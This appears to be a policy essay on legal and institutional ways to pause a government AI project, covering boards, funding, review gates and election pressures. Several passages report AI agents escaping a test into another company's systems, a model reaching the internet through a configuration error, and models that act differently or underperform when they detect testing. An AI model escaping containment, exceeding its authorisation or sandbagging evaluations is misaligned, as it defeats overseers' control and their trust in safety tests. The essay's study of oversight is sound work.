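In October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary as members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force has no statutory authority (Stan 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it would have to rely on another body's legal powers to halt anything. Days before the announcement, the vice president had praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super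 intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

Others want the government to take much more control. In 2024 a congressional commission on China urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax, paid in shares, on the largest AI companies. According to Black Engineer's *America's New AI and Quantum Tech Strategy*, the government would use its votes and board seats to block harmful decisions. The publisher Steve Forbes objected that ownership would blur the line between regulator and participant. It might also give the Treasury an interest in a rising share price, and so a reason to let risky work continue. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) calls for full public ownership. The R Street Institute's *The United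 States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes government control altogether.

### A plan for stopping a government project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contains the most detailed plan for pausing a state AI project. It takes no position on whether the United States should start such a project.

Under this plan, any member of the technical staff who suspects an extreme and imminent danger could have a training run stopped at once. One designated colleague would carry out the request, and the project would keep that person away from the model so that the model could not manipulate them. The staff would then have to justify the halt to the project's compliance and risk teams, perhaps within an hour, and to the board and a senior official a few hours later. Longer halts would need approval from more senior people.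 If nobody lower down resolved the concern, the board would decide whether to resume. Toyota gives its factory workers a similar power with a cord that stops the production line.

The president could also order an immediate halt, for example if a rival state threatened military action over the project. For security reasons, the data centre would have no outside connection, so the order would go through the same designated person.

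Even without an alarm, the project would have to stop at four kinds of checkpoint: before a model's main training, after it, before anyone inside the project uses the model for research, and before the model gains access to more systems or data. At each checkpoint, the technical team would present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe enough. Work could continue only if a supermajority of the board accepted the safety case.

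Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that it may not be possible to write a convincing safety case for models far more advanced than today's before the project can train them, and concludes that pauses are likely. A pause might last until researchers made a scientific breakthrough, which could take longer than any electoral term.

Congress would create the board by law, and its members would be civilian technical experts. The board would rule on whether a step was technically safe and leave strategy towards other countries to the wider policy establishment and a specialised geopolitics division. Hastings-Woodhouse would have the president appoint members with the Senate's approval, as at two existing nuclear bodies. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can inspect weapons sites but cannot make the Energy Department follow its advice, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has binding powers.

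### What the 2026 dismissal rulings change

Hastings-Woodhouse wrote nine months before *Slaughter*. Under that decision, a president can probably dismiss at will the members of a board that can forbid a training run, and the exception for the Federal Reserve in *Cook* would not protect them. Trump had already dismissed one of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five members, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025.

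Congress could limit the damage from dismissals by requiring a fixed number of votes for approval, even when seats are empty, instead of a fraction of the members then serving. Suppose only two of the board's five members accept a safety case. If approval required four fifths of serving members, the president could dismiss the other three, and the remaining two could approve the next step. A fixed requirement of four votes would prevent this because a board with two members could not approve anything.

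The president would then need the Senate to confirm replacements, because federal law on temporary appointments does not cover members of boards that run independent agencies. A friendly Senate might confirm them within weeks, or take a recess long enough for the president to fill the seats alone, although it usually holds brief sessions to prevent that. The rule therefore leads to a public contest over appointments after what would otherwise be a private dismissal, but it cannot protect a pause that both the president and the Senate want to end.

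### Other proposals for the power to stop

American law barely addresses who may halt an AI system. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) examined forty legal and policy instruments from the United States, Europe and Asia and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop or when operation might resume. Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, but Perez argues that a switch is the smaller part of the problem. A law must also settle who may use it, on what evidence, and who is responsible if they act wrongly or too late.

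Perez also reviewed 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI, which two language models had sorted, and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. For AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, the usual obstacle was technical, not legal. Perez therefore proposes a duty to maintain the means of stopping an agent at every point where it could be halted, with emergency powers over the computing infrastructure it runs on. A state project would need the same means, because a board's order to pause a model doesn't work if copies keep running elsewhere.

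In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues prefer to set thresholds in advance for when AI that automates AI research becomes dangerous. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety or into spreading existing AI. They are unsure whether slowing down is worthwhile, and they oppose creating a new regulator that politicians or companies would be likely to misuse. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, published a five-part plan for legislation in December.

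Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, would rather have no national project, because they think it would carry a high risk of war, permanent authoritarian rule and loss of control of the AI. They favour an international "Off Switch", the technical and legal means for countries to jointly stop dangerous AI work. Their institute campaigns for such a halt, but supporters of a national project still need to answer their question of how the project would recognise that its own strategy had become too dangerous.

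### A pause is not like a grant budget

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, only to a small group of network defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that at 5:21pm on 12 June the company received an order to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter.

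A funding agency can argue about a grant for months, but this halt took effect the same day. A dangerous training run might leave even less time. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks it is hard to rule out a system that improves itself within hours, and that possibility is the main reason for letting junior staff stop a run.

When officials act that quickly, few people can check their evidence. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described it only verbally. Perez notes that the government has not published the order or stated its legal basis. The president had signed an executive order on AI a week earlier, but it did not say who may halt a model, and it expressly declined to authorise compulsory approval before release.

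The two sides also disagreed about what the evidence meant. The government believed that someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Such a dispute is much harder to settle than one over whether a scientist has kept an embryo beyond 14 days. It could be harder still in a state project, because some models can tell when they are being tested and may deliberately perform badly or hide how they would behave outside the test.

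Ministers who pause an AI project may fear that they are handing another country a military advantage, and Hastings-Woodhouse expects that fear to tempt a project into tolerating some risk of catastrophe. Most grant programmes do not face this pressure, though a biologist whose money arrives late may lose a discovery to another laboratory.

On 26 June the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), after the company had trained a filter to block the bypass. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the two weeks had served to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Officials could justify almost any decision with a test that vague.

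The companies disliked the procedure. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process with clear rules. OpenAI, which had delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Although both companies had products to sell, a halt without a procedure is also a poor model for a state project, because the official who imposed it could lift it just as easily.

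The June order shows that an administration opposed to most AI regulation could still stop a model within hours, less than five months before national elections. However, the order stopped another organisation's product and did not halt any training or cancel an announcement a minister had planned, so the government gave up much less than it would by pausing its own project.

### What OpenAI's pauses can show

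OpenAI halted some of its own work twice in 2026. In July, about 700 of its AI agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training. It paused again in September, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

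Reuters also reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. Zvi notes in *AI #195* that the company had released the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 19 November.

These pauses show that a developer can stop training its best models and start again within days, without obvious lasting damage to its business. They provide little evidence about a year-long pause. They also don't show that a developer will wait for outside approval, since OpenAI decided for itself when to resume. In October two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, published other weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified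 the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

A government might find pausing easier in one respect, because a single national project could apply one set of limits without fearing a less careful company at home, whereas OpenAI's customers can move to a competitor. But a company has to worry about courts and regulators, while a state project may answer only to the ministers who want it to succeed. Hugging Face detected the July break-in before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. If a similar failure stayed inside a secret project's own buildings, there might be no outside victim to report it.

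### Do voters want speed?

American polls cast doubt on the usual argument for insulating a pause, which assumes that elections push governments towards faster development. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a commentary on the November 2026 elections, Wiblin cites figures showing that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if that slows development.

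Wiblin wants slower development and cites polls secondhand, but other surveys had similar results. In spring 2025 Gallup found that 80% preferred to keep safety and data security rules even if that slowed AI development, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development. A survey that autumn for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, found that 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or wanted none at all.

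These answers may not predict how people would vote. Most respondents to Gallup's 2025 surveys also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and a government could present a pause as surrender to a rival. Wiblin himself ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the 2026 result. The pollsters asked about AI in general, and support for caution might weaken once a particular project promised jobs or a cure.

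Even so, the polls change the calculation for the invented ministry that wanted a demonstration before an election. It expected to gain 10 from the demonstration and gave the expected later harm of 15 half weight, so it went ahead. Suppose that voters would make it lose 20 instead if they learned before polling day that it had ignored a safety warning, and call the chance of their learning this *p*. The ministry now goes ahead only if

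10(1 − *p*) − 20*p* > 7.5,

or if *p* is below one in twelve. Even a government that gave the later harm only a tenth of its weight would hold back if *p* were above about 28%. A fixed penalty of 3 did not restrain that government, but a moderate chance of publicity does.

If voters favour caution, electoral pressure supports a pause as long as voters know about the decision. Insulating the project would then remove that support. Politicians may still want speed because they fear a rival, believe in the technology or expect voters to see only the successful demonstration. A pause needs protection from those politicians, and hiding the decision from voters would weaken that protection.

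### Eight weeks before an election

In this hypothetical case, a government runs its country's only frontier AI project. Eight weeks before an election, a new model finishes training and reaches the checkpoint before internal use. Its safety case fails because the model behaved well only when it could tell it was being tested. The government wants to use the model anyway, hoping to announce a medical discovery before the vote. Most of the evidence is secret.

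If an agency like ARIA ran the project, its chief executive could refuse to continue it. The minister could then direct the agency to continue on national security grounds, on the same day and without telling Parliament. In Britain, Parliament dissolves 25 working days before a general election, so there would be no MPs to question the minister in the last five weeks before the vote. If the chief executive agreed with the government, the minister would not need to issue a direction.

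Guaranteed funding would not stop the model either, because the money would arrive regardless of the findings in the safety case. In the United States, it could even remove an obstacle. A project funded annually needs a new appropriation by 1 October, about five weeks before a November election, and either chamber of Congress could block it. Congress would more likely pass a stopgap, so the chance of a block is small, but a ten-year guarantee would eliminate it.

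A board whose members had for-cause protection would do much better. If only two of its five members accepted the safety case and the law required four to accept it, the government would have to accuse at least two of the others of misconduct, give them a hearing and probably face them in court. Lisa Cook kept her seat at the Federal Reserve throughout such a court case, and eight weeks would hardly be long enough to finish one. In Britain a government could change the law instead, but it would have only about three weeks before Parliament dissolved, and the House of Lords could delay the bill past polling day.

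Without that protection, the president could dismiss the three opponents, and whether the model stayed off would then depend on the voting rule. If only serving members counted, the other two could approve turning it on the same day.

A review gate could work without a protected board. Suppose the law bars spending on the model's use until an independent inspector has approved the safety case and the approval has been public for 60 days. With the election eight weeks (56 days) away, even an inspector who gave in to pressure on the first day could not make the model available before then. If the law instead let a minister sign the certificate, as Nunn–McCurdy does for weapons, and set no waiting period, the gate might delay use by only a few hours.

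| Device | Who appoints and dismisses the people who decide? | Who controls the money? | What happens if nobody acts? | What is the quickest override? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency like ARIA | The minister chooses the chair, who chooses the chief executive | The minister, through a yearly grant | Work continues | A security direction, the same day and possibly in secret |
| Guaranteed money | The government, as before | Nobody, until the guarantee ends | Work continues | None needed |
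| Board with for-cause protection | The government appoints, but must prove cause to dismiss | The legislature | Work stops | A new law, in public |
| Board without it | The president, at will | The legislature | Work stops | Dismissals, the same day, if only serving members count |
| Gate with an independent inspector | Depends on the inspector's terms of office | The law blocks it until the finding and the wait | Work stops | A new law, or a waiver if the law allows one |

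### When the board wants to continue

In the reverse scenario, the board thinks the model's safety case is sound, but a serious AI accident abroad has alarmed voters and the government wants to stop the project.

How easily the government can stop the project depends on whether the board has a veto over it or runs it. If the law only forbids using the model without the board's permission, the government can still order its own staff to stop, because permission does not oblige anyone to use the model. But if the legislature has put the board in charge of the project, as it puts a central bank in charge of interest rates, the government must change the law or wait for members' terms to end. For-cause protection would then keep a dangerous project going even if both ministers and voters wanted it stopped.

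Guaranteed funding also complicates a pause. The US law against withholding appropriated money makes no general exception for a president who thinks the work is unsafe. The president could probably tell government employees to stop an experiment while continuing to pay them, but a contractor with a signed agreement might sue.

| Device | Government wants to continue | Government wants to stop |
|---|---|---|
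| Agency like ARIA | It can order the work to continue | It can order the work to stop |
| Guaranteed money | Nothing stands in its way | It may have to keep paying |
| Protected board with a veto | The board can stop it | It can stop without the board |
| Protected board in charge of the project | The board can stop it | The board can refuse to stop |
| Unprotected board | It can replace the members, slowly if empty seats count as refusals | It can stop |
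| Gate with an independent inspector | It needs the finding or a new law | It can stop |

A protected board with a veto and a gate with an independent inspector both restrain a reckless government without preventing a cautious one from pausing. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan has the same asymmetry, because the president can order a halt alone, while a restart needs a safety case and a supermajority. The law should also bar the board from lifting a president's halt by itself.

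A government that can easily stop a state AI project could abuse that power, for instance by closing a useful project to win a few districts with nervous voters. But its successor could restart the work after a new safety review.

### Combining the devices

The American constitutional problem is less serious if the devices work together. Suppose Congress bars money for each new stage until four of five board members approve it, and pays the board and its inspectors under a standing law. A president who dismisses three members leaves too few to approve anything. If he withholds the inspectors' pay, nobody can examine the safety case, and the next stage gets no money. Attacking the safety staff would therefore delay the project he wants, whereas it would help him if work continued by default.

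He could still get round the law in other ways. Managers might call the new model an update of an old one, so the trigger should depend on something harder to disguise, such as the computing power used to build it. AI companies' own safety policies have called for new tests after increases of two to six times. The government might also hand the model to a contractor, so the ban has to apply to the model no matter who holds it.

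Guaranteed funding can support a pause if it covers salaries and safety research but excludes the next training run. Employees who raised an alarm would then not put their colleagues out of work, and managers would have useful work to give staff during the pause.

Passing such a law would be difficult. According to Wiblin, Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November 2026, too few to override a veto on their own. Wiblin suggests using bills that a president can hardly refuse to sign, such as those that fund the government. A condition on next-stage spending would fit easily into such a bill. It could cover a programme like Genesis, which already depends on annual appropriations, without Congress first having to create a new agency.

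### Emergencies, secrecy and capture

A rule that keeps a model switched off could do harm in an emergency. If another country's AI were attacking hospitals' computers, the paused model might be the best defence. The law could let the president waive the gate once for 28 days, with any renewal subject to a vote in the legislature. This would still leave time to respond to a real attack. If the president could renew the waiver without a vote, two in a row would cover the eight weeks before the election.

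The waiver could also allow one use while still forbidding others. The Commerce Department reopened Mythos 5 to trusted partners before the public regained Fable 5, which gave some defenders a tool without lifting the whole order. A president could likewise use the paused model to repair hospital networks while the bans on further training and the campaign announcement stayed in place.

The fear of a foreign rival is harder to address, because no domestic law can make another country pause. A pause of eight weeks might not matter much, but one of several years could. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a separate research programme on ways to verify that other countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI. The programme could begin before any pause and would need less secrecy than the main project. Until such methods exist, the public will struggle to tell whether ministers are right when they claim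 that a rival is about to overtake them.

Secrecy also weakens the protection that voters' caution provides, since voters cannot punish a decision they never hear about. The government could publish the fact of a halt, the board's vote and the name of anyone who overrode it, while sending the technical evidence to legislators from both main parties. A rival would still learn from this that the project was in difficulty, so the government might reasonably delay publication by a few days, but a delay of eight weeks would conceal the override until after the election.

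Because halts are public, a board member who supported the opposition could announce one during the campaign to embarrass the government. The requirement to publish reasons would help later reviewers detect this, though perhaps only after the incumbent had lost. A staff member might also use a false alarm to sabotage the project. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit that damage by requiring senior approval for any halt longer than an hour or, in a weaker version, by letting staff request a halt but not order one.

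Capture, in which a body comes to serve the interests it is supposed to check, is a particular risk here because few people understand frontier models and a national project might hire most of them. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting board members from independent evaluators such as METR and Redwood Research, and cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. General distinction in computer science would therefore be a poor qualification. But a board drawn mainly from safety organisations might share their assumptions, and critics would accuse it of having opposed the project from the start.

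Outside evaluators would act as a check on both the board and the project if the law gave them enough access. METR and Redwood could find weaknesses at OpenAI, but they could not make it wait until they had tested the repairs. In a state project, the law could require that people who do not report to its managers run a second test before training resumed. Those people would need security clearances, which the executive could refuse if it wanted to continue. If the law treated a missing test as a failed one, refusing clearances would keep the model switched off.
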